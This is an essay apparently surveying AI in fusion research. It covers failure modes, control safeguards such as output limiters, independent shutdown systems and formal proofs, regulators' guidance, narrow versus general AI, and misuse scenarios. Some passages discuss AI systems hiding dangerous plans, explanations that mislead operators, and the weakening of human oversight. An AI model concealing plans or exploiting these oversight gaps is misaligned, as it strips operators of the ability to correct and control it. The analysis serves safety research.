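A more general reply was that a system with no model of human minds would not hide its plan, so its operators could ask for a full account, see the deaths in it and change the goal. But without such a model, the system may be unable to work out what people would count as a full account. It might output only a drug's structure and a list of predicted benefits, including "reduced mortality", and nobody would realise what that meant. Asking repeatedly is also risky, because operators who reject every plan that looks dangerous will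 end up with one that looks safe but whose dangers may just be harder to see.

A language model's explanations can mislead without any intent to deceive. In *A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to command a simulated nuclear reactor, a simulated steam turbine and a small real generator, and to explain each command before carrying it out. Much of what it wrote was accurate. Its predictions of the reactor's final fuel temperature, which an operator could usefully check, were off by only 0.39°C on average. But its closing assessment was identical in all 4,500 reactor cases, because it was identical in the training records, so it carried no information about the command it accompanied. In the generator explanations, the model also described predicted voltages and currents as if it had already measured them.

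As in Armstrong's drug example, a fusion system could produce a harmful design without any hostile plan. Suppose a design system has to maximise a plant's electricity output over ten years and satisfy every materials test now available. It might choose a wall alloy that turns brittle in the twelfth year, because that alloy would meet its goal as well as a durable one. Reviewers could miss the flaw because they lack long-term data on damage from fusion neutrons.

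### How bad each failure could be

These failures differ greatly in severity. A wrong prediction may waste an experiment, while loss of control could be impossible to reverse. The table gives a judgement of how plausible each failure is for three kinds of fusion system.

| Failure | Plasma controller | Surrogate model | System that designs whole plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | Expected sometimes, if it relies on a learned predictor | Expected, especially outside the training range | Expected |
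| Damaged machine | Plausible | Plausible if someone acts on a wrong result | Plausible once someone builds the design |
| Flawed design that passes review | Does not produce designs | Plausible as a contributing cause | Plausible, and the main worry |
| Loss of control | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Depends on its breadth and what it can do |

A bad controller could ruin an expensive fusion machine, but it is unlikely to cause a disaster for the surrounding area, because physics limits the harm it can do. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in its proposed fusion rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), the machines that developers now plan to build stop on their own when something goes wrong and need no active cooling afterwards to keep radioactive material confined. The NRC expects a credible accident to give a person outside the site a low dose,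 for example less than 10 millisieverts, or roughly three years of natural background radiation.

A flawed design can affect more reactors than a bad command. If a surrogate model underestimates the heat reaching a reactor wall, and a company builds fifty plants to a design based on that estimate, all fifty have the fault. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is most dangerous when the fault takes years to appear, because the company may have built many plants by then.

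Designing a whole plant also involves many more considerations than controlling a plasma or predicting turbulence. The TCV controller dealt only with coils, currents and magnetic fields, and the turbulence networks from van de Plassche's team took nine inputs. The forum critic listed some things that could affect a single substation. Sensitive electronics next door might need protection from its electrical pulses, heavy snow would call for a steep roof, and cooling pipes would need space. Trucks might be unable to reach one side of the site, the usual cement supplier might have gone bankrupt, and a nearby colony of bats might rule out tools that produce ultrasound. Few specifications would include all of this, and human engineers fill the gaps from general knowledge.

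A design system limited to fusion physics will miss requirements that nobody wrote down. Catching them takes so much information about weather, companies, law and wildlife that the system is no longer narrow, and it probably includes a good deal of information about people too. Engineers can instead use several narrow tools and combine the results themselves, but they then have to do much of the checking that the AI was supposed to eliminate.

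For people to lose control of the system, it would also need a way to act, such as buying parts, running robots or writing software. The forum's defender wanted to keep those powers apart, with the main AI sending each purchase request to a separate, tested system. That is sensible, but the separation has to last through years of pressure to make the process faster.

### What would count as control

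Limits on actions are the simplest safeguard. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) suggest using conventional software to restrict an AI component's inputs and outputs. Operators can then trust the surrounding system and rely less on the AI. Such a check would also catch some errors that the model misses. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, 39 turbine commands, all for power targets above 218.4 megawatts, fell outside the simulator's valid range.

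Fixed limits like PACMAN's work only if every command they permit is safe, but in a plasma, whether a command is safe can change from moment to moment. In the failed tearing experiment on DIII-D, every command was within the limits, and one of those limits, the minimum beam power, kept the controller from preventing the disruption.

Operators also need a way to shut the machine down that does not depend on the AI. The protection system should therefore have its own sensors and software and be able to override the controller. It also has to bring the plasma down gently to avoid damaging a large tokamak, which is a difficult control task.

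Human approval is useful when people have time to check the AI's output. The nuclear regulators CNSC, ONR and NRC classify AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how independently the system acts. When AI helps to design a safety system, engineers can verify its output before using it, so the regulators ask for a robust verification process. People may be unable to verify each output in time if AI runs a control or protection algorithm, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failures.

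Approval can become a formality even when there is time for a proper review. The regulators warn that people may stop monitoring a system that usually works, and so stop being an effective backup. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) adds that AI could erode the skills of operators, researchers and the regulators themselves. The sabotaged test cases from the forum discussion would help keep reviewers attentive, but would not restore knowledge they had lost.

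Aguirre also asks for a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify this probability for an AI component. Engineers can estimate it from a long run of successful experiments, but the estimate no longer holds if they retrain the network or the machine changes. The regulators also think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance.

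They suggest getting the assurance from the system around the AI instead. As an illustration, suppose a learned controller fails in one experiment out of 100, and a separate protection system fails to respond one time in 1,000. If the two are independent, both fail in

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

of experiments, or one in 100,000. If the figure for the AI is badly wrong and the controller fails every time, the protection system still limits the damage to one experiment in 1,000. But if 5% of the controller's failures come from a broken sensor that also blinds the protection system, the combined rate is about 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. That is fifty times worse than the first figure. Engineers can therefore meet Aguirre's demand for the whole machine without knowing much about the network, provided that they can show that the backup really is independent.

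### How far formal proof can go

A formal proof can give certainty about software. Consider a limiter that receives a command a from a neural network and passes on

u = min(max(a, L), H)

where L and H are the lowest and highest permitted values. For any number a, the result lies between L and H, and the proof takes a few lines. A careful proof would also cover the case in which a faulty network outputs something that is not a number, since ordinary comparisons can handle that badly. Keep the Future Human gives another example of a property worth proving, which is that a person can shut the system down. Aguirre hopes that AI itself will help to find the harder proofs.

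Proofs about the plasma also need assumptions about physics. Suppose the plasma's edge can approach the wall at no more than 5 metres per second, and a backup controller needs 4 milliseconds to take over and stop the movement. The edge can then travel at most 5 × 0.004 = 0.02 metres, or 2 centimetres, so the plasma will not touch the wall if the backup starts to take over while the gap is larger than that. In a real proof, the maximum speed would have to come from experiments and simulations, and an instability that nobody had seen before could exceed it.

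Surrogate models have the same weakness. Engineers might prove that a model's predictions always conserve energy, which would rule out some absurd results, but the predictions could still put the heat in the wrong place.

For a system that designs whole plants, the hardest part is writing down what to prove, and better software for finding proofs would not do that. A proof shows only that a design meets its specification, as the battery and the balloon did. Tegmark's plan, in which an untrusted AI builds a tool and proves that it meets a human specification, has the same gap. The plan protects people against a dishonest AI, but not against requirements they left out of the specification.

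### What regulators ask for

The three regulators, CNSC, ONR and NRC, have so far offered principles for AI in reactor control, and they state that their joint paper contains neither requirements nor guidance. They recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can understand how it fails. They say a company that wants AI in a control room should work out which existing standards apply and address the gaps. It should also keep several independent layers of protection and plan how control passes from the AI to a person and back. The regulators add that the consequences of failure in some uses may be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify.

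They also recommend watching for drift, in which conditions gradually move away from the training data. A fusion machine would be prone to this as its walls wear and its operators raise the power.

In 2024, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas needed clarification. Practical trials have mostly dealt with easier uses than control. ONR (2026) completed a seven-month project with industry on computer vision and data classification. The resulting report, *Regulatory sandboxing*, does not set out a formal regulatory position. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes an international exercise on real-time monitoring of nuclear power plants.

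Most of this work was written for fission. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive and the environmental regulators oversee fusion plants, which ONR does not license. The NRC proposes to treat fusion machines as a type of particle accelerator and to license the radioactive material they use and produce. An applicant would describe the machine, its operating and emergency procedures, staff training, maintenance, and the method for tracking radioactive material. The description would have to cover shielding, radiation monitors, and all interlocks, which are devices that block unsafe operation. Nothing on this list refers to AI. The NRC could still ask about an AI controller that affected radiation safety and attach conditions to the licence.

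US law gives the NRC until the end of 2027 to finish the rules, but states can already issue licences. On 31 August 2026, Tennessee granted one to Type One Energy, as Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026) reported. The company can now start work near Oak Ridge, where it plans to build a prototype stellarator and then a 400-megawatt power plant.

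Radiation rules of this kind leave much of the risk from a plasma controller to the company that owns the machine. If a controller wrecked a tokamak without releasing radioactive material, the loss would fall mainly on the company, its investors and its insurers. They have good reason to ask how likely the controller is to fail, even if the regulator does not.

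## Whether general systems do fusion research better than narrow ones

Companies that build fusion machines want AI that is safe and does the job well. If general systems did most fusion research better than narrow ones, many laboratories would use them even if they carried more risk.

### Why users may prefer agents

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems limited to giving advice will lose out to agents, because agents have advantages in cost and intelligence.

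If a person must approve an AI's advice, and their part takes half the time of each decision, even a perfect AI can at most double the speed. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. People may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

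People are often not the slowest part of fusion research. Suppose a tokamak needs fifteen minutes between discharges to cool its magnets, and the physicists need ten minutes to agree on the next settings. They can talk while the magnets cool, so an agent that decided instantly would not allow any more discharges per day. The argument for replacing people with an agent is stronger at a commercial power station, whose owner would otherwise have to pay operators around the clock for decades.

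The argument about intelligence is that an agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose physicists want to find the heating power at which a plasma enters H-mode, a state that holds heat better, to within 1% of the machine's power range. If they fix the schedule in advance, they need about 100 discharges, spaced 1% apart. If they always test the middle of the remaining range, each discharge halves it, and seven are enough because 2⁷ = 128, which is more than 100. For a precision ε, the number of tests falls from about 1/ε to about log₂(1/ε). In real plasmas the threshold shifts with density and the condition of the wall, which complicates the search, but choosing each test this way can still greatly reduce the number needed.

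Choosing experiments well matters a great deal in fusion, where experiments are scarce. However, physicists already choose each discharge based on earlier ones, so an agent has to choose better than they do, not just better than a fixed schedule. Branwen offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can restrict itself to giving advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does harm, but fusion has few recorded failures.

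Neither argument requires the agent to be general. One of Branwen's examples is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. It acted and chose its own experience, but it only played Go. The magnetic controller on the TCV tokamak is also a narrow agent. The essay is therefore a much stronger argument against AI that only advises than against narrow AI.

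It does suggest a pressure towards breadth, though, because an agent gains from every extra layer it can control, including which data it collects, which outside software it uses and how its own network is designed. A fusion agent that searched the literature, wrote its own analysis programs and redesigned its own network would no longer be narrow.

Part of the forecast has come true. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because users want it. Branwen also listed things that could slow the change, such as regulation and the fear of rare disasters, and fusion companies face both.

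### Which system suits which task

Whether general or narrow systems do better fusion research depends on the task. The table gives a judgement for late 2026 and shows how people check whether a result is right.

| Task | How people check a result | Which kind of system is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the plasma | Sensors, within milliseconds | Narrow |
| Fast simulation | Comparison with a full simulation, then with experiments | Narrow |
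| Reading logbooks and papers | An expert goes back to the original | General |
| Writing code | Test runs, often within minutes | General |
| Planning experiments | The experiment, after days or months | General for ideas, narrow for choosing settings |
| Designing a plant | Building and running it, over years | Neither has shown that it can |

Narrow systems are better for control because general ones are too slow. Chen and colleagues found that the software DIII-D now uses takes one to two billionths of a second per parameter on an ordinary processor core. At that rate, a language model with ten billion parameters would need ten to twenty seconds for a single step of its output. An AI chip would be much faster, but even a short answer would take many steps.

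Understanding logbooks, by contrast, takes knowledge of ordinary language as well as physics. An entry might record that a heating beam failed, or that the team repeated a discharge because someone had left a camera off. A surrogate model or plasma controller cannot process such entries.

### A narrow model that leads its field

The best recent evidence for specialised systems comes from weather forecasting, which, like plasma simulation, has to predict turbulent flows. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in August, described a hurricane model that Google DeepMind developed with forecasters. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues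 to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that up to 6 September it had predicted the paths of that season's Atlantic storms better than any other public model or the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

The model was trained only on weather, using nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. Forecasters can therefore look at 1,000 possible outcomes for each storm, up from 50 the year before, and are more likely to see the rare ones in which the storm suddenly strengthens. A fast surrogate model could similarly help fusion operators by showing them the few runs in a thousand that end in a disruption.

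The model is narrow, but it is broader than the models it outperformed. Forecasters used to need a coarse global model to predict a storm's path and a detailed local one to predict its strength, but the new model predicts both. Google DeepMind can't fully explain why it predicts strength so well from data on a 28-kilometre grid, which is far coarser than the grids of traditional models. A nuclear regulator might find this lack of explanation harder to accept than a weather forecaster does.

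Fusion will struggle to repeat this success because it has much less data. *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026) presents a model trained on more than 8,000 discharges from over a decade of experiments, but those discharges total only about twelve hours of plasma. Weather forecasters also find out within days whether a forecast was right, and they get new storms to learn from every year for free. The hurricane model's record shows how good a narrow model can be, but it was compared with physics simulations and other weather models, not with a general system.

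### Language models in nuclear research

On 1 May 2025, Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave fourteen teams one day to try ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on research problems, six in fusion and eight in fission. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models were good at surveying literature, finding gaps in it and breaking a project into tasks. One fusion team used ChatGPT to turn its notes into a complete concept paper within a few hours.

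The models did worse when the work became specific. A team looking for reactor materials got a sensible ranking of five known candidates but no truly new alloy. Another team, studying how to reduce radioactivity by choosing particular isotopes, got some wrong values. A team working on how helium nuclei heat the plasma found incorrect citations. None of the fourteen teams ended the day with code ready for real use.

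The result on code is now the most out of date. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), a review, describes language-model agents that reproduced published particle-physics measurements from start to finish, given only the data and earlier papers. Agents at BESIII, a particle-physics experiment, carried out complete analyses from plain-language requests and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Other agents write the input files for simulations of reactors and radiation shielding, run the simulations and process the results.

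Teams at Oak Ridge also faced obstacles that a better model would not have removed. They could not give the models access to restricted simulation codes, some important papers were behind paywalls, and the team that wanted to label fusion data could not get the datasets it needed.

Agents have also started to operate equipment. The review reports that the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray laboratory in California, has deployed a language-model system for its accelerator controls. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes several similar systems but notes that researchers have explored long-running physical experiments much less than purely computational work. Mistakes are also more serious on a tokamak than at an X-ray beamline, because a poorly chosen plasma setting can damage the machine, whereas a poorly chosen X-ray measurement usually wastes time.

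### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialized systems will outperform general ones. They start from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. A method does well on one kind of problem because its assumptions suit that kind. Resources are also limited, so a system that spreads them over many tasks has less for each. Tasks can interfere during training, when a change that improves performance on one worsens it on another.

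Advocates of narrow AI argue that separate systems should handle unrelated tasks, such as predicting protein structures and folding laundry. They point to AlphaFold, which made its breakthrough by concentrating on protein structure. They also note that some large general models send each query to specialised parts of the network, which suggests that even general systems gain from dividing up the work.

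One objection to narrow systems is the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson, but they distinguish a designer's knowledge of a domain from a model's focus on it. They argue that as computing power grows, designers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein model, but the model will still do better if it works only on proteins.

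The theorem supports them less than it seems to, because it covers every possible problem, including countless ones with no pattern. Real scientific tasks share mathematics, physics and language, so learning one can help with another. The paper itself acknowledges that training on several tasks can help when they share a structure. Experiments are needed to find out how much of that structure fusion research shares with other tasks.

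*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 250 questions about laser fusion and related physics, written by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the chip company Nvidia. Each model tried every question three times without internet access. Three language models graded the answers without being told which model had written them, though two of the graders, GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra, were also being tested. An answer with a serious physics error could score no more than 40%.

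One of the systems compared, Prospero, was specialized for fusion. The team started with an open model of 49 billion parameters and trained it further on about 1.3 million scientific documents, selected with keywords from laser fusion. The team then trained it on about a million questions and answers.

| Model | Type | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 63.2 |
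| Gemma 4 with literature search | Smaller general model | 48.5 to 49.4 |
| Prospero | Fusion specialist | About 40 |
| Gemma 4 | Smaller general model | 34.7 |
| Prospero's starting model | General | About 30 |

The scores support both sides. Prospero scored 10.7 points higher than the same model without specialised training, as Goldfeder and colleagues would predict. But the leading general models did far better without any such training. The test compares systems a laboratory could actually get, but it does not isolate the effect of breadth, because the general models also had other advantages over Prospero, such as newer designs. Access to papers raised Gemma 4's score by about 14 points, a larger gain than Prospero got from specialised training, although the two started from different models. For GPT-5.4, access to papers made no significant difference.

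No model was reliable. Markers found serious errors in 58–71% of each model's answers to the numerical questions, which is a strong reason to have language models run a simulation code instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. Radha and colleagues warn that a good score does not amount to expertise in the field and that the rankings will change as models improve. They advise laboratories to test existing models before paying for specialised training.

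Prospero's training also matters for safety because it produced a fusion specialist that isn't narrow. As an intermediate version was trained on more fusion material, its score on a general science test fell, mainly because it left more questions unanswered. Training on broader material reversed the decline. Only about 17% of the questions and answers in the final training mixture concerned fusion, and Prospero ended up better at general science than the model it started from.

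The system that Goldfeder and colleagues want would not be narrow either. They define superhuman adaptable intelligence as the ability to learn to outperform people at any human task, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. A laboratory might see only specialized versions of such a system, but the system's owner could have it learn almost any other task. The paper's argument is about performance, so advocates of narrow AI can't use its conclusion to argue for safety.

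### The Riemann hypothesis and the cost of checking

The most striking result from a general system in 2026 was in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Claude is a general model, not a specialised theorem prover, so the proof is a strong counterexample to the idea that specialised systems will be the ones to solve the hardest problems.

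Mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how. Lean's standard library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Several separately written programs then checked the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

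People can check the proof much better than they can understand it. Rubinstein's own guide, a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not yet prove in ordinary mathematical language. Mathematicians can accept this gap because the computer check establishes whether the theorem is true.

In fusion engineering, a proof can show that a computer solved a simulation's equations accurately, but only experiments can show how well those equations describe a real plasma. The Livermore researcher's prediction that laser fusion would need 1,000 joules was about 2,000 times too low, and a computer-checked proof that his model gave that number would not have revealed the error.

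The time needed to check each attempt also limits how an AI can search. If it needs 1,000 attempts to find something that works, and a computer checks each one in a minute, the search takes about 17 hours. If each attempt needs a tokamak discharge, with one every fifteen minutes, the search takes 31 eight-hour days of machine time. If each needs two years in a neutron beam, the attempts add up to 2,000 years, and the beam can hold only a limited number of samples at once. Guessing well on the first few attempts matters far more in the last case, but it is a different skill from working through a huge number of possibilities.

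Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Fusion research involves both kinds. Researchers can test whether a program runs correctly, but not which experiment is most worth a month of machine time. Many of fusion's slowest problems fit neither description. For example, whether a reactor wall will last ten years has a definite answer, but finding it may take ten years.

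Kapoor and colleagues also expect human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than its capability does. This fits fusion, where waiting for deliveries and licences causes much of the delay. A laboratory could therefore switch from narrow to general systems without the first power plant arriving much sooner.

### Systems that combine narrow and general AI

Laboratories are already building systems that are hard to call either narrow or general. Some are foundation models, which learn from a large body of data and can then be used for many tasks. *TokaMind* (Boschi, Ordonez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) presents one from IBM and the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The model learned by filling in hidden parts of 50-millisecond stretches of measurements from MAST, a British tokamak. This required it to learn how the measurements depend on each other, which is useful for many tasks.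 *TokaMark* (2026) provides an open set of tests for AI models on MAST data.

These models do more jobs than a single surrogate, and researchers hope to extend them to other machines. They are still narrow in the sense that matters for safety, because their data describe plasmas and contain nothing about people. Adding logbooks and scientific papers would be a natural way to make up for the shortage of data, but the models would then learn language and start to acquire the broad knowledge that makes general systems more worrying.

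Other systems use a general model to run narrow tools. In *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025), a language model coordinates software for designing laser-fusion experiments. A fast emulator predicts how a design will behave, the language model examines the resulting images and plots, and the process repeats until the design performs well. This resembles Drexler's collection of AI services, except that a general model coordinates them.

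The loop has a weakness that neither part has alone. An emulator is least accurate outside its training range, and some of its errors there will make bad designs look excellent. A person who tries a few designs may never come across such an error, but a system that tries thousands and keeps the best will tend to select these bad designs because the emulator rates them highly. Engineers therefore need to run the winning designs through the full simulation before building anything.

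Some X-ray laboratories divide the work differently. A control platform called Lightfall lets a language model operate a beamline, but a separate statistical program can choose each new measurement based on earlier results. The language model makes the system easier to set up, and the statistical program provides much of the benefit that Branwen expected from agents. A fusion laboratory could copy this arrangement and give the language model no access to the plasma controls.

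General models can also write narrow tools. At the Oak Ridge workshop, a team had AI models write a machine-learning program that used sound and strain measurements to predict how far a material had degraded. Its predictions accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the data, although the team had trouble getting working Python code and said the method needed extensive validation. Such a program runs without the model that wrote it. If someone has checked the code, the operator gets a tool that contains no information about people and cannot act outside its task. But the laboratory still needs a general system whenever it wants a new tool.

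### Keeping a system narrow

The most dependable way to keep a system narrow is to limit what it learns. The hurricane model knows nothing about chemistry or computer hacking because its data contained none. This approach works for tasks that use measurements, such as controlling or simulating a plasma. It works poorly for reading and writing, because a model that learns language from a large collection of text also learns about many other subjects.

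Designers can also limit how people use a system. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) calls for more non-conversational AI and for modular systems in place of all-purpose assistants, mainly out of concern for users, workers and the environment. For fusion, a form that accepts only plasma settings would give a user fewer ways to ask for something harmful than a chat window would. However, if a general model sits behind the form, anyone who gets past the form can use all of the model's knowledge.

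Goldfeder and colleagues would have engineers design how specialist systems work together, instead of assuming that cooperation will emerge by itself. In a fusion laboratory, the turbulence model might pass only heat flows to the plasma simulator. A person would have chosen each connection and could remove it.

Developers would also need to test whether a system had stayed narrow. The Prospero team used a general science test to check that its model had not lost too much ability. A developer who wanted a narrow model could use the same kind of test for the opposite purpose, investigating any model that scored better than chance outside its field. The test would have to cover abilities that matter for safety, such as writing software and persuading people, and the developer would have to repeat it after every round of training.

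Retraining matters most for models that anyone can download, which now include the hurricane model. A language model already has most of the knowledge needed for a new purpose, while someone trying to turn the hurricane model into a hacking tool would have almost nothing to build on.

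## How fusion research and its AI tools could be misused

A model trained only on plasma data is of almost no use to a hacker, but someone could still misuse it for the kind of work it was built to do. Fusion shares some of its physics, fuel and equipment with nuclear weapons, so this risk remains even when people fully control the tools. Dual use, which means having both peaceful and harmful uses, takes a different form in fusion machines, AI tools and published knowledge.

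| What someone could misuse | What they would also need | What can limit the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| A fusion machine | Control of a large, expensive site | Inspections, monitoring and export rules |
| An AI tool | A copy of it or access to it, and usually equipment or data to use it with | Restricted access and a narrow range of outputs |
| Published knowledge | The skill and materials to apply it | Review before publication |

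Published knowledge is the hardest to control. Inspectors can return to a plant, and a company can close access to a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a paper or an AI model once people have downloaded it.

### The garage fusion generator

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes how a helpful AI tool could lead someone to release dangerous knowledge by accident. He imagines asking GPT-N, a future version of the GPT language models, to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works as promised, he shares the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power.

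However, he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. GPT-N's answer would have been yes, but nothing in his request prompted it to include this. Since the plans are widely used, other people eventually work it out, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

The device is imaginary. Real fusion machines are large industrial projects, and no one knows how to build a garage version, let alone one with this flaw. One reader called the premise far from reality and added that a design is not the only obstacle to making a weapon. Wentworth uses the generator to make a point about AI tools, which rests on three premises:

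1. Nobody can undo the release of information. Some people hope to make AI safer by allowing it only reversible actions, but an AI that shares no information is of almost no use.
2. Users do not know what to ask. AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for people to understand, and those are the problems whose dangers people are most likely to miss.
3. Tools leave safety to their users. A table saw is safe only if the person using it is careful, and most people can see how a table saw might hurt them. They cannot see this with a complicated new machine.

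He concludes that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on a person asking the right questions. Designers can do better, as with table saws that stop when the blade touches skin. In the comments on the essay, he told a story about an aeroplane with identical levers for the flaps and landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land, until someone put a small rubber wheel on one of the levers. He thought the AI problem was worse, more like a cockpit with many switches and dials where nobody knows which settings matter.

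Wentworth also compared the two approaches to rolling dice. A designer who deals with a danger rolls once, while a danger left to users means a new roll every time someone uses the tool. If each use has an independent chance p of a serious oversight, the chance of at least one in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, this comes to 63% after 100 uses and more than 99% after 500.

### Replies to the scenario

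Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that nothing is inherently safe. A knife is a tool, but nobody would give one to a baby. Advocates of tool AI had claimed only that a tool would not work against its users, because it does not pursue goals of its own. The generator story does not contradict that claim, because GPT-N never tries to harm anyone. Shah wanted an argument that the danger was likely or severe enough to deserve attention, not just an example of something going wrong.

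After Wentworth explained the dice, Shah accepted more of the argument but still thought it too strong. Accident rates have probably fallen over the last few centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and programmers already use software tools to find their own mistakes. He hoped the chance of an error would keep falling quickly enough for the total to stay limited. If the chance is p in the first year and each later year's chance is r times the one before, the expected number of errors over all time is

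p + p·r + p·r² + … = p / (1 − r)

If the yearly chance of an error starts at 10% and halves every year, the expected total is 0.2 errors. If it falls by only a tenth each year, the expected total is one. Shah's hope is reasonable for accidents that people survive and study, but it is less reassuring for Wentworth's generator, where a single mistake is enough for disaster.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, asked whether the AI mattered to the story, since a human inventor could spend years designing the same generator and publish it after missing the same problem. He suggested ordinary precautions, such as training inventors to look for unexpected consequences, structured interviews, and red teams, which search for ways to abuse a design. These would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. An AI could not eliminate it either, because no AI knows everything.

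Wentworth largely agreed that the AI was not essential. He thought the ability to notice subtle problems should grow along with the ability to design complicated machines. An AI that speeds up design work without speeding up the search for dangers widens the gap. In his view, asking the AI which questions to ask does not fully close this gap, because a user who cannot judge a design may not be able to judge the AI's assurance that the design is harmless.

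Two later commenters objected to treating the story as an example of misalignment, in which an AI pursues something its users do not want. GPT-N does what its user asks, and other people cause the harm by misusing the result. One commenter said the story was about the spread of a very dangerous technology, and recommended keeping powerful models off public download sites and limiting what released models can do.

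Better control of the AI would not have helped, and restricting access would have solved only part of the problem. One commenter proposed letting only the AI's designers use it. Wentworth agreed that restrictions were necessary, because otherwise anyone could ask the AI for a weapon. But a small, well-meaning group could still ask for a generator, miss the danger and publish the plans.

One reader pointed out that a language model might even make such oversights more common. Suppose 100 people invented the generator, and 99 saw the danger and stayed quiet, while one missed it and wrote an article about the invention. A model asked for such an article would imitate that one person, because the other 99 would have written nothing.

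### What remains of it for narrow tools

Wentworth's scenario requires a general model that can invent a new machine from a plain-language request. The magnetic controller on the TCV tokamak can't invent anything, and a stranger who obtained a copy would need a tokamak with the same coils to use it. Releasing the controller would be as irreversible as releasing the generator plans, but it would do little harm.

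The premise about users still applies, and a narrow AI makes the problem worse in one respect because it can't warn users that a result could be dangerous in the wrong hands. A plasma controller, for example, has no model of people, which makes it unlikely to deceive them but also unable to warn them. Wentworth thought that an AI needs more of its own understanding of what people want as it handles more complicated problems. A commenter suggested that an AI should help only once it believes the user understands the consequences. Both proposals would require an AI with broad knowledge of people and society, which a narrow system is meant to lack. Laboratories that choose narrow tools therefore have to rely on people to spot dangerous results, using precautions like those Byrnes proposed.

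The potential for misuse depends on the tool. Few people outside fusion research have any use for a surrogate model of tokamak turbulence. Models of laser-compressed fuel are more sensitive because their subject overlaps with weapons physics. A system that designs whole plants comes closest to GPT-N, since its users might receive a design that nobody fully understands. Even a flawless design could be dangerous in someone else's hands. This is a separate problem from errors of specification, which could make the design harmful to its owner.

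### Danger from knowledge itself

In a 2025 essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that the danger comes from scientific understanding itself: "Deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use." His main example is quantum mechanics, which helped produce modern materials science, semiconductors and much of biomedicine, but also nuclear weapons. In his view, nobody could have had those benefits without the harm, because the same knowledge led to both.

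Nielsen then asks whether there might be a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of killing most of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that such technologies exist. Nobody knows of one yet. But if they exist, anything that greatly speeds up science would also speed up their discovery, and a powerful AI could put them within reach of people who now lack the expertise.

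He therefore thinks that loss of control is less fundamental than most discussions assume, and that the main issue is the power AI confers, whether people or the AI end up using it. He even worries that research on making AI controllable could backfire by making powerful systems easier to sell. If he is right, advocates of narrow AI need to show more than that a fusion tool will stay under control, because a perfectly controlled tool could still discover something dangerous.

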